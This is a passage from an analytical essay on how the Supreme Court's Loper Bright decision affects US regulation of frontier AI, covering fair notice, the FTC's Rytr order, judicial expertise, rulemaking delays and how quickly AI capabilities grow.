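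By the same logic, Loper Bright lowers the standard of fair notice wherever courts no longer defer. A developer that predicts a ruling wrongly has a weaker fair-notice defense, though judges may be easier to predict than agencies. The change is smaller for the FTC because courts usually reviewed its legal interpretations without Chevron deference even before Loper Bright.

The developer in the example would know the three-part test. It would also know from Wyndham that it could be liable even if criminals did the immediate damage, and that the FTC can act when harm is likely but has not yet happened. If criminals had misused an earlier model in the same way, the developer could hardly claim to be surprised. But it would not know how much testing was enough, because that depends on how a judge weighs the model's benefits against the injury. It is easier to say that a hotel should not use "micros"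 as a password than to say which safeguards a new model needs. The developer would have clearer notice of what could lead to a deception charge, since it knows what it has promised the public about safety.

A new AI statute could give developers better notice, depending on how Congress wrote it. Specific wording does more for notice than a change in who interprets vague wording. If the statute required developers to test models for specific dangerous abilities before release, they could read their duties in the text. But a list of abilities might soon be out of date, a problem the Senate committee foresaw in 1914. If Congress let an agency set the tests by rule, developers would learn their duties from the rule. The stricter standard of notice would probably apply again, because courts would have to respect the agency's choices. If Congress required only "reasonable care", developers would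 know little more than they do now.

The FTC's case against Rytr shows that courts may have little to do with whether AI policy is accountable. Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing tool with a feature for drafting reviews and testimonials. In September 2024, about three months after Loper Bright, the FTC accused it of an unfair practice and of providing the "means and instrumentalities" for deception, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Rytr settled, and the resulting order banned it from offering any AI service dedicated to reviews or testimonials, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action*. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented.

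By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that he and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only sitting members of the five-seat commission. They set the order aside, concluding that the original complaint "failed to satisfy the legal requirements of the FTC ...", as quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird. They also cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, under which the commission was to review old orders that might burden AI innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes their objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

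This was the kind of reversal that Gorsuch feared, because the statute had not changed. It was also the kind of accountability that Kagan values, because voters had elected a new president and the policy changed with him. All of this happened after Chevron was overruled, but no court ever decided whether selling the tool was unfair, because the company settled and so never got a judge's independent reading of the statute.

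### Has the power gone to Congress or to judges?

Many critics of Loper Bright share Goodwin's complaint that voters cannot punish a judge, and say the decision moved power to the courts, not to Congress. The Cato Institute sums up the two views of the decision as the end of "judicial abdication" and "a massive judicial power grab". In her dissent, Kagan accused the majority of turning itself into "the country's administrative czar" and listed the development of AI among the subjects on which judges would now play a commanding role. She argued that agencies at least report to a president who answers to the public. That is truer of the FTC now than when she wrote it, because in *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026) the Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

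Kagan doubted that every statute has a single best meaning. Congress once told two agencies to reduce aircraft noise over the Grand Canyon and achieve "substantial restoration of the natural quiet". Someone has to decide how much of the park must be quiet, and for how many hours a day. Kagan thought this was a policy choice that interpretation could not settle.

The majority replied that resolving an ambiguity is legal work, which judges do with the ordinary tools of interpretation and not according to their policy preferences. That is more convincing for some statutes than for others. Whether a 3-horsepower motor is "small" under the 1992 energy statute is largely a question about words and context. But a judge who decides, without deferring to anyone, whether an AI model's benefits outweigh the injuries it is likely to cause is weighing social harms and benefits, which is much closer to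 Kagan's example.

The majority's other reply, that Congress can still delegate openly, is stronger and might even cover the FTC. The Third Circuit quoted the Supreme Court's statement in an earlier decision that Congress "intentionally left" development of the 1914 phrase to the commission. If a court treated the ban on unfair practices as a delegation too, judges would enforce only its limits, including the 1994 test.

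But if Congress can delegate this easily, Loper Bright does not force it to make the major choices itself. Legislators can still avoid a difficult vote by using a single flexible adjective, such as "reasonable". In 2025, as Caputo notes, the Court also declined to revive an old doctrine that would limit how much Congress may delegate. Supporters of the ruling can fairly respond that an open delegation is at least deliberate. Voters can see that Congress handed over the decision, whereas under Chevron a careless ambiguity had the same effect. This is a real but modest gain in accountability.

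### When no rule exists

Loper Bright improves accountability for the text of a law, since voters can more easily tell who chose the words and who decided what they mean. But it may weaken accountability for results by making it harder to hold anyone responsible for what happens, including when the government does nothing.

Suppose an agency uses an old statute to require safety tests for frontier AI, a court rejects its reading, and Congress does not act. If an untested model later causes a disaster, the agency can blame the court, the judges can say they only read the statute, and members of Congress can blame each other. If courts had been likely to defer to the agency, both the agency and the president who supervised it would have found it harder to excuse a failure to act.

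A supporter of Loper Bright could answer that if elected legislators cannot agree on a rule, having no rule is the democratic outcome. This is persuasive when Congress has debated a proposal and rejected it. It is much less persuasive when Congress's silence dates from 1938, because no legislator then made any choice about AI. Loper Bright also shifts the burden of action. Under Chevron, opponents of a reasonable rule generally had to persuade Congress or a new administration to undo it. Now, once a court has rejected a rule, they only have to stop Congress from passing a bill. A year after the decision, Harris saw no sign that Congress was taking up its new responsibility.

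Caputo argues that the public cannot hold officials accountable for actions it cannot understand or trace to anyone. On this view, the Court was right that government had become too hard to oversee, but its remedy weakens expert agencies just when advanced AI and other new risks require more expertise.

Agencies may also turn to less visible methods, such as what Ball calls "governance by email". President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report on the training and safety of models that used more than 10^26 computing operations. Ball supported basic reporting, but feared that officials who received the reports might then informally ask a company to change a safety practice or delay a release until after an election. Only the company would have standing to sue, and he was unsure on what grounds it could do so. He thought this kind of governance "undoubtedly worse than Chevron".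 Chevron deference applied mainly to rules that agencies had made in public.

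## Can judges decide technical questions about AI?

Justice Kagan also objected that ending Chevron deference would make judges decide questions they do not understand, and she used AI as her example. At the January 2024 argument in *Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce*, the companion case to *Loper Bright*, she asked the fishing companies' lawyer, Roman Martinez, to imagine that Congress had passed an AI bill. The bill expressly delegated many decisions to an agency, but it also left gaps by accident because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on this subject. She asked whether Congress would want a court or an agency to fill those gaps when the normal methods of legal interpretation could not resolve them.

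Martinez answered that Congress wants courts to interpret the law, not make policy. He said Congress should set the rules for AI and can give agencies some discretion, but interpreting the laws it writes is the courts' job. Kagan replied that Congress knows courts are not competent to decide every question that will come up. "We don't even know what the questions are about AI," she said, "let alone the answers to them." Martinez granted that AI was "a trickier example" than fishing fees. When Justice Gorsuch asked whether any part of Martinez's argument depended on judges deciding policy questions about AI, Martinez said no.

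Kagan returned to AI in her dissent that June, writing that the decision gives courts the power to make "all manner of scientific and technical judgments".

### The argument from expertise

Under Chevron, a court deferred to an agency only after trying every legal tool it had. Kagan's argument concerns the ambiguities that remain at that point, not judges' ability to read difficult statutes. Resolving some of those ambiguities requires knowledge of facts or policy that legal training does not provide.

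Justice Kagan's dissent in Loper Bright includes an example from drug regulation. The Food and Drug Administration regulates "biological products", which include proteins, so someone has to decide whether a chain of amino acids counts as a protein only if the amino acids come in a specific, defined order. Few judges would feel confident answering that, while the agency probably has scores of scientists who could discuss it. Another example is the western gray squirrel. The Fish and Wildlife Service must protect endangered "distinct" populations of a species. The squirrels in Washington State live apart from the rest but differ little from them genetically, so someone has to decide how much geographic and genetic separation matter. The service has already applied the word "distinct" to other animals and has seen how each approach works in practice.

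The majority replied that agencies have "no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities" and that courts do. Chevron required deference even on the many ambiguities that have little to do with an agency's technical field. On technical matters, the majority wrote, judges can draw on briefs from parties and outside groups who know the subject well. An agency's view can also be especially informative when it rests on facts within its expertise, and Skidmore respect lets judges take that knowledge into account. Kagan called the claim about competence "malarkey", arguing that the questions left over after legal analysis do not mainly call for legal skills.

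The two sides disagree about what a judge is doing in these cases. If "distinct" has a single best meaning, as the majority believes, expert knowledge helps a judge find it, and good briefs can supply that knowledge. If the word allows two equally good readings, the judge has to choose between them, and even a perfect understanding of squirrels would give the judge no special claim to make that choice.

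### Do agencies "know things"?

At oral argument in *Loper Bright*, Justice Kagan said that "agencies know things that courts do not". Fitzhenry and Canaparo (2025), in *Judicial Humility and Reticence in Administrative Law*, attack this claim. Both work at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favors limits on agency power. They borrow a test from Paul Ray, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations. Under this test, expertise justifies deference only if the agency has it, needs it to decide well and uses it, and the court neither has it nor can reasonably learn it. Courts often check whether the agency meets its conditions, but they tend to assume that judges could never learn what the agency's experts know.

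Fitzhenry and Canaparo think judges could usually decide technical questions about AI. They argue that expertise can be taught, because experts learned most of what they know from other people. While an agency is writing a rule, its experts have to explain their reasoning to political appointees and other officials, many of whom have little training in the subject. The experts could give a judge the same explanation.

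Judges also handle technical material in other fields. In the patent case *Teva v. Sandoz*, the trial court had to decide what "molecular weight" meant for a drug whose molecules varied in size. The term could mean the weight of the most common molecule, a simple average, or an average that counted heavier molecules more. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal trial judges have had to decide whether an expert witness's methods are scientifically valid before a jury can hear the testimony.

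Fitzhenry and Canaparo add that agencies often present value judgments as expertise. They quote a 2001 article in which Kagan, then a professor, wrote that officials often make decisions "for reasons having little to do with expert knowledge".

Experts can teach judges much of what they know. A judge could learn in an afternoon that fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing AI model, usually with a much smaller set of data. Learning which test results tend to mislead takes longer, because it comes from running many tests. A political appointee at an agency can question its staff for months and ask them for more data. An appeals court usually has a fixed written record, the briefs and perhaps an hour of argument, and the experts on each side may contradict each other.

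The point about value judgments supports Kagan's argument as much as it weakens it. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* lists expertise and political accountability as separate assumptions behind Chevron. If the hard part of an AI rule is deciding how much risk to accept, neither the agency's scientists nor a judge has special authority to decide it. Fitzhenry and Canaparo would send more of these choices back to Congress, whose members have larger staffs than judges and could learn from the same experts.

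### Three kinds of AI dispute

How much Loper Bright requires of judges depends on whether a dispute is about law, technical evidence, or both.

A dispute about AI can be purely legal, such as whether an old statute covers software at all. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, for its AI reporting requirement. FedScoop's *Chevron’s downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence laws* reports that experts disagreed about whether the Act allowed this. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI and national security specialist, thought the requirement was open to challenge. Matt Mittlesteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, thought the Act's provisions on assessing the defense industry were "crystal clear" and could easily cover it. A judge could settle that question without knowing how a language model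 works. Loper Bright gives judges the last word on such questions, and the argument for deferring to agencies because of their expertise is weakest here.

Suppose that Congress bans the release of any model that substantially helps people make biological weapons, and tells an agency to test for this. The agency gives two groups of volunteers the same planning exercise, and the group with access to the model does better. The developer objects that the groups were too small, the exercise was unrealistic, and a search engine would have helped just as much. This dispute is about what the test shows, so a court would still apply arbitrary-and-capricious review and ask whether the agency had answered those objections sensibly. EU courts also give regulators leeway on technical assessments. Kagan's warning about scientific judgments is therefore too broad if it means that judges will now decide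 for themselves what every safety test shows.

Disputes that mix legal and technical questions are harder to classify. Suppose a statute requires safety tests before a company releases a "new model", and a company takes a model that has already passed and fine-tunes it on chemistry papers. Whether the result is a new model depends on what Congress meant by the phrase and on how much the extra training changed the model's abilities. It also depends on policy. If every small update counts as a new model, testing could become very expensive, but if no update counts, a company could add a dangerous ability after the test.

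Justice Barrett raised the same problem at the Relentless argument, using the example of a product that promotes healthy cholesterol. She suggested that a court might define "dietary supplement" and "drug", while the agency decides which category the product belongs in, since that depends on how it works in the body. Martinez broadly agreed, but wanted courts to keep control of the legal part. If a statute lets an agency choose red, blue or green, he said, the agency makes that choice, but the court decides whether pink counts as red. In the fine-tuning case, a court might hold that a model is "new" if its abilities have changed significantly, and leave the agency to judge whether a particular model meets that test.

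Kagan doubted that courts can separate the two tasks neatly. In a 1944 case, the Supreme Court deferred to the National Labor Relations Board's view that newsboys were "employees". The board was applying the word to a particular job and also helping to settle what it meant. Kagan wrote that she would be glad if the majority meant to let courts keep deferring on such mixed questions of law and fact, but she suspected it did not. The majority described the older cases as inconsistent and limited to decisions closely tied to the facts.

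The Supreme Court still requires deference to agencies on some questions that mix law and fact. In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), it unanimously told appeals courts to defer to immigration authorities on whether undisputed facts amount to "persecution". That ruling relied on the immigration statute, so it does not settle whether courts should defer to agencies under an AI law.

How the agency acts may also affect the outcome. If it decides case by case, using test results for each fine-tuned model, its decisions will look like findings of fact. If it announces a rule that a certain amount of extra training always makes a model new, a judge is more likely to treat that rule as an interpretation of the statute and look for the best reading. A clause letting the agency define "new model" would avoid much of this problem. Without one, the loss of Chevron deference is most likely to leave a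 technical choice to a judge when a question mixes law and fact.

Changing technology makes these questions harder. At the Supreme Court argument in Loper Bright, Paul Clement, who represented the other group of fishing companies, said it might be hard to tell whether broadband is an "information service" or a "telecommunication service", but the answer could not change from one day to another. Justice Sotomayor replied that the technology and its uses would change over time. Clement accepted that facts change, and called fitting 2023 broadband into a 1996 statute "a granddaddy of a problem", but he insisted that it had a definite answer.

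Clement's position leaves an agency some flexibility. If fine-tuning mostly changed a model's tone when Congress passed the law, but later began to add dangerous abilities, the agency could treat more fine-tuned models as new without changing what "new" means. It would have to show that the facts had changed, with evidence a judge could follow.

### How well do judges handle technical cases?

The best-known recent mistake came the day before *Loper Bright*. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court blocked a federal plan to reduce air pollution that drifts across state lines. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion, as first released, referred several times to nitrous oxide (laughing gas) instead of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The Court soon corrected the error.

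The slip was embarrassing, but it did not affect the reasoning. The majority faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for not explaining whether its plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. The case involved arbitrary-and-capricious review, so Chevron deference would not have kept it from the justices. Judges already had to deal with technical records before 2024.

At the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Kagan said of the justices that "these are not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet". No agency's interpretation was at issue, and she suggested that the problem might be one for Congress. The Court resolved the case without deciding how far the law protects recommendation algorithms. Judges who recognize the limits of their expertise can sometimes avoid a technical question, but a court reviewing an AI rule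 may have to answer it.

*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001), a survey of 400 state trial judges about the standards in Daubert, gives some reason for concern. Only 6 percent of the judges showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4 percent clearly understood error rates. AI safety tests raise the same issues, since a test can miss a dangerous ability or report one that is not there. The survey is old and did not cover federal judges, but it still weakens Fitzhenry and Canaparo's use of Daubert, because the Supreme Court's confidence that judges could do this work does not show that they do it well.

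Patent cases are not very reassuring either. *Practice Makes Perfect?* (Schwartz, 2008) found no clear sign that appeals courts overturned trial judges' readings of patents less often as those judges gained experience. But a reversal shows only that two courts disagreed, and losing parties are more likely to appeal close cases. In *Teva*, the trial judge heard from experts and settled on one meaning of "molecular weight". The specialist patent appeals court found the term too unclear for the patent claims to be valid. The Supreme Court then told the appeals court to give more weight to the trial judge's findings of fact, partly because a judge who has heard all the testimony has a better chance to learn the science. The appeals court again found the term too unclear.

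### Help for judges

Judges can most easily get technical help from good briefs. Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told FedScoop that agencies would probably spend more time explaining their reasoning to judges. Outside experts can also file briefs. But the companies that build frontier AI can pay for excellent briefs too, and they employ many of the people who know the models best. A judge who gets two confident but contradictory accounts of a safety test may understand it no better than before.

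Trial judges can also appoint a neutral expert or a technical adviser. This would help most in a lawsuit with live witnesses, such as an enforcement case against a developer. It would help less with challenges to federal rules, because many go straight to an appeals court, which hears no witnesses and relies on the agency's record. If experts disagree about how to measure a dangerous ability, the choice of adviser could largely determine the outcome.

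Congress could send AI cases to a specialist court, as it did with patent appeals in 1982. Judges who saw the same issues repeatedly would not have to relearn the subject for each case. But AI disputes arise under laws on consumer protection, exports, communications and much else. A court that heard all of them would be hardly more specialized than an ordinary one, while limiting it to frontier models might leave it with very few cases. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, already reviews a large share of agency interpretations, which gives its judges experience with regulation but not necessarily with AI.

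Reference books are a cheaper way to prepare judges for technical questions. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, publishes the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which explains subjects such as statistics and epidemiology. The manual can teach a judge lasting principles, such as why a small sample gives an uncertain result. But it is updated too rarely to be a good guide to the latest AI models, since the 2011 edition stayed in use for more than a decade.

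All these aids could help a judge understand the fine-tuned chemistry model, but they would not settle how much extra risk should trigger a new round of tests.

### How much do agencies know about frontier AI?

Representative Don Beyer, a member of a bipartisan House task force on AI, told FedScoop that leaving gaps in AI regulation to "judges and law clerks with no relevant expertise" was "a recipe for disaster". Agencies have an advantage over judges only if they have the relevant expertise themselves. The Food and Drug Administration has long employed people who study proteins, but an agency that applies a general consumer statute to a frontier model may have few people who have ever tested one.

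In 2024 the US had no single agency in charge of AI, as Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, pointed out. Suzette Kent, a former federal chief information officer, thought Loper Bright made it more important for the government to hire and keep AI specialists. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, was set up to test advanced models and develop standards, not to issue binding rules. The Federal Trade Commission can take a developer to court but does not specialize in frontier models. Unless the two work together, the officials who understand a model best may not be the ones who apply the law to it.

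*Chevron* deference generally went to the agency that administered a statute, on the assumption that the agency knew the subject, though the Supreme Court sometimes checked whether it did. Fitzhenry and Canaparo cite *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), a case about doctors who prescribed drugs for assisted suicide. On their reading, the Court required an agency to be using its own expertise before it could get deference. Even before *Loper Bright*, a court that applied this condition to AI might have refused deference to an agency with no AI staff.

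Developers know more about their unreleased models than agencies or courts do, because they have the training data, the internal test results and the models themselves. An agency may start nearly as ignorant as a judge, but it is better placed to learn. It can hire specialists, consult companies and outside researchers, and run its own tests if it has access to the model. If the first test is inconclusive, the agency can design a better one. A court reviewing the agency's decision can find the evidence inadequate and send the case back, but it cannot run the test itself.

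## How fast do agencies respond to new technology?

An agency may learn about a new technology faster than a court can, but turning what it learns into a rule usually takes years, as it did under Chevron deference. By a rough estimate, the end of deference adds about five months to the average important rule, much less than the time agencies spend writing one. The delay could be far longer if a court decides that the agency has no authority over the subject, or if the agency expects to lose in court and never proposes the rule.

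Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argues in Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024) that agencies need legal leeway to keep up with AI. Agencies already exist, employ specialists, and usually have broad instructions from Congress, such as to protect the public interest, so they can apply an old mandate to a new technology without waiting for a bill. He calls them the "first line of defense" and thinks that Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine have left front-line decisions to the AI companies. He doubts that Congress will fill the gap when it cannot pass a budget. Bullock adds that before 2024, courts deferred most on technical questions in "an area of rapidly changing technological and competitive circumstances", which would have helped an agency that wrote rules for AI.

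Wheeler is comparing agencies with Congress. An agency can be quicker than Congress and still be much slower than the technology it regulates.

### How long a rule takes

Much of the work on a rule comes before the public sees a proposal. The Energy Department spent about three years on its electric motor standards before proposing them, then finished them within four months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 rules from start to finish in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The Securities and Exchange Commission averaged about one year, the Environmental Protection Agency five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration seven, according to a letter from Towns (2009), chair of the House committee that requested the study. Each average covers only four rules.

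Executive agencies must also send significant rules to a White House office for review, normally before proposing them and again before finalizing them. *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, from CEI, a think tank that favors deregulation, puts a typical review at about two and a half months. In the GAO sample, this review led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules that went through it. One change let dietary supplement makers keep reserve samples for two years instead of three. The Securities and Exchange Commission was exempt at the time, which might partly explain its speed. But a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took, according to an overview of the research on the legal website Jotwell. In February 2025 President Trump extended White House review to independent agencies, including the FTC and the FCC.

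After an agency proposes a rule, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment. The agency then has to answer significant comments and revise the rule, which generally takes longer than the comment period. A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is major, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

Estimates of how long rulemaking takes vary because they start counting at different points and cover different rules. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports data from the consumer group Public Citizen showing that economically significant rules took about two and a half years, and almost four at the EPA. Rules that began with an advance notice asking for ideas averaged over four years. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* found a median of 13 months from an initial notice. It also found that the Occupational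 Safety and Health Administration took about a decade, while the Medicare agency took a little over a year.

These totals do not include lawsuits. The court ruling on the motor standards came in 2011, the year after the final rule, but a case that reaches the Supreme Court takes much longer. The fisheries agency issued the observer rule at issue in Loper Bright in February 2020, and the Court ruled in June 2024. A rule often stays in force during a lawsuit, so the lawsuit does not always delay its effect. If the agency loses, it may have to start again with a new proposal. Good figures for these second attempts are hard to find, but three years is a reasonable guess for an important and contested rule.

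### Has rulemaking ossified?

Many scholars of administrative law believe that rulemaking used to be much faster. They argue that it has "ossified" since the mid-1970s as courts, presidents and Congress each added demands. Judges began to examine agencies' reasoning more closely, the White House asked for cost-benefit analyses, and Congress required studies of paperwork and the effects on small businesses. As a result, they say, agencies now take too long to make rules, abandon proposals, or avoid rulemaking by issuing guidance and press releases.

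If the thesis is right, restoring Chevron deference would not make agencies respond much faster. Courts slow agencies mostly through arbitrary-and-capricious review, which makes them build a long record and answer objections whether or not courts defer to them on the law.

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) compared about 2,800 proposals that the Interior Department published from 1950 to 1990, before and after the end of 1975. In the later period, the department issued over 50 percent more rules a year and finalized about 88 percent of its proposals, compared with 89 percent before. However, it took longer to finalize them. It had finalized about 90 percent of the earlier proposals within a year, but only 65 percent of the later ones, and it took two years to reach 90 percent. Only 17 rules took five years or more.

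Agencies spent some of the extra time explaining their rules. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959, the department could answer every public comment by stating that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986, a rule about signs and structures in a park opposite the White House included nearly 6,000 words on the comments. The longer explanations are more useful to citizens and judges, so not all of the delay was wasted.

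Other studies cast doubt on ossification. *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2012), by the same two scholars, found no sign that procedures had systematically hampered federal agencies since 1983. According to Jotwell, William Jordan studied 71 cases in which courts sent rules back to agencies and concluded that judicial review "did not significantly impede agencies in the pursuit of their policy goals."

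Richard Pierce, a law professor, disagreed in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He thought the fair test was whether agencies meet the deadlines Congress sets for rules, and they rarely do. He also gave weight to the many specialists who work with particular agencies and regard delay as a serious problem.

The Interior Department's record may overstate how quickly agencies would make rules on AI. The study measured time from the proposal, so it left out the years of drafting beforehand. The department was also slower when the science was complicated and the stakes were high. The Fish and Wildlife Service finalized almost all of its ordinary rules within a year, but slightly under 60 percent of its endangered species rules. A rule about dangerous abilities in AI models would probably have more in common with the endangered species rules.

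Agencies can also delay rules deliberately. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), a study of more than 11,000 rules, found evidence that agencies finalize rules quickly when the political climate is favorable and wait when it is not. More deference from judges would not speed up an agency that was waiting for a friendlier Congress.

### Drones and driverless cars

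The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had Chevron deference throughout its work on small drones, but took eight years to write its main rule. It set up an advisory committee in April 2008 and received recommendations a year later. In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to produce a rule. The agency missed the August 2014 deadline, published a proposal in February 2015 and issued the final version in June 2016. The rule let people fly drones under 55 pounds for work, in daylight and within sight of the operator, once they had passed a test. The FAA had missed deadlines before. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the agency met legislative requirements in half or fewer of the cases GAO examined.

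Only 16 of those 98 months came after the proposal. The FAA spent most of the time deciding how small drones could share the sky with passenger aircraft and getting a proposal approved within the government. Meanwhile, it let companies fly under individual exemptions, and had granted more than 5,000 by the time the rule came out.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration moved much faster on automated driving. On June 29, 2021, it ordered about a hundred carmakers and technology companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance, the most serious of them within a day of learning about them. The agency issued the order without first publishing a proposal or taking comments, and companies had to start reporting within weeks. It amended the order that August and again in 2023 and 2025. It enforced the order in 2024, when the robotaxi company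 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after leaving out of its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

The highway agency could act quickly because it asked for less and had clear authority to do so. Federal law lets it investigate vehicle safety and order manufacturers to hand over information. Its order required named companies to report crashes but did not set a safety standard for their cars. The FAA was writing permanent rules for anyone flying small drones commercially, which required notice-and-comment rulemaking. Judicial deference explains little of this difference in speed. An AI agency with express power to demand test results and incident reports could act about as fast as the highway agency did, though the Commerce Department chose the slower route of proposing a rule when it sought AI reporting in 2024.

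Agencies can also skip the proposal stage for "good cause", for example in an emergency. GAO found that agencies issued 128 major rules without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025, including 55 in response to COVID-19. Outside the pandemic years, they issued only two to ten a year. After an AI disaster, an agency might well be able to put a rule in force at once and take comments later. But it would still need a statute that gave it power over AI, because good cause only excuses it from the procedure.

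### Ten doublings

AI is changing much faster than most things agencies regulate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Most of the tasks involve software.

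If the trend continues, horizons will therefore double ten times during a three-year rulemaking, a roughly thousandfold increase. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A thousand times that would be more than 13 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but an agency that started drafting today could not assume that the models covered by its final rule would resemble today's.

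The rate at which AI time horizons double seems fairly well established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of more than two. The meaning of a doubling is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons also do not measure danger, so a model with a horizon twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

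How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on how the agency writes it. A fixed threshold based on computing power might miss the models that matter within a year or two. A duty to test each new model before release and report serious incidents could last much longer, because the tests could change under the same duty.

Agencies can also amend their rules. *Dynamic Rulemaking*, by Wagner, West and colleagues, counted 462 revisions to 183 original rules, about two and a half per rule. According to Jotwell, the data go back to the 1970s and cover the EPA, the FCC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Agencies had many reasons to make these changes even when no law or order required them to review old rules. An agency could therefore start with a modest AI rule and improve it. But two or three revisions, in some cases over decades, would be far too few for a technology that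 changes as quickly as AI.

Loper Bright could make it harder for agencies to update their rules if judges treat every amendment as inconsistency and give the agency's interpretation less weight under Skidmore. Bressman and Stack argue against treating amendments this way. In their study, agencies often amended rules that courts had upheld, usually because facts had changed, a new situation had come up or the original rule contained mistakes.

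### How much delay does the end of Chevron add?

A simple calculation separates the effect of deference from the general slowness of rulemaking. Suppose that someone challenges every important rule in court, that each loss delays a rule by three years, and that agencies used to win 70 percent of the time and now win 57 percent, in line with the counts of court decisions before and after Loper Bright. The expected delay from losing has then risen from 10.8 months (30 percent of 36) to about 15.5 months (43 percent of 36). The extra 4.7 months is a little more than one doubling of AI time horizons, compared with ten doublings during the writing of the rule itself.

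The answer depends heavily on the new win rate, which is uncertain.

| Agency win rate now | Where the figure comes from | Expected added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | Top of the margin of error for the 57% count | 1.1 months |
| 57% | The count itself | 4.7 months |
| 47% | Bottom of the margin of error | 8.3 months |
| 16% | New rules in the first six months after Loper Bright | 19.4 months |

The last row is probably much too pessimistic, since many of those rules would have lost under Chevron as well.

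Several assumptions seem to make the 4.7-month estimate too high. Most major rules face no legal challenge, Loper Bright may not have caused the whole fall in the win rate, and a court may strike down only part of a rule or leave it in place while the agency repairs it. But the calculation also assumes the agency wins on its second attempt. If the agency kept trying until it won and faced the same odds each time, it would lose an average of 0.75 times per rule instead of 0.43, and the added delay would be almost a year.

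A bigger weakness is the assumption that the agency can try again at all. An agency can return with the same policy and better evidence if a court found its reasoning poor, but better evidence may not help if the court rejected its reading of the statute. If the Energy Department had lost the motor case, it could have written a new rule for motors of up to 1 horsepower, but it could not have brought back the 3-horsepower limit. If a court holds that an old statute does not cover AI models, the agency may have no narrower rule to write, and only Congress can give it that power.

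In December 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration required hobbyists to register their drones, about two months after announcing the plan. It moved that quickly by skipping the proposal stage. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in May 2017 because a 2012 law had barred the agency from making new rules about model aircraft. Chevron deference would not have helped the agency, because the law's text was clear. Congress restored registration in the annual defense bill in December 2017.

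Seven months is a short wait, but drone registration was a minor matter compared with controls on frontier AI. If all 13 of the extra losses in every hundred cases were of this kind, and Congress took ten years to respond, the average added delay would be 15.6 months. If Congress never responded, an average would be meaningless, because some rules would come a little late and others never.

### Rules that agencies never propose

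The calculation also leaves out rules that an agency never issues because its lawyers advise against them. Bullock warned of a "chilling effect" on agencies' willingness to adopt controversial interpretations. The long drafting period makes this more likely, because an agency usually has to put years of staff time into a rule before it learns whether a court will accept its authority. Even a moderate drop in its chances could lead it to work on something safer.

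Dropped rules can matter even if they are rare. If agencies dropped one important rule in ten, and the same protection arrived five years later in another way, the average delay across all important rules would be six months. That is longer than the total estimated delay from losing additional lawsuits.

A chilling effect on rulemaking is hard to measure and can make agencies look faster. Johnson, in *Ossification's Demise*, found that the EPA generally finalized rules within one and a half to two years, and that rules subject to the strictest procedures did not take much longer. Johnson warned that rulemaking times might shorten because the agency was avoiding its most contentious subjects. Yackee and Yackee could not test for this at the Interior Department either, because their data began with published proposals.

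The White House reviewed 98 economically significant rules in 2025, down from 172 in 2024, according to CEI, even though the 2024 count used a higher threshold. But the drop would probably have been steep even if Chevron had survived. Trump had ordered agencies to offset the cost of each new regulation by eliminating at least ten old ones, and agencies often rush out rules in a president's last year. A later administration that wanted to regulate AI would be a better test of how much agencies hold back because of the courts.

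## Can Congress legislate on fast-moving AI?

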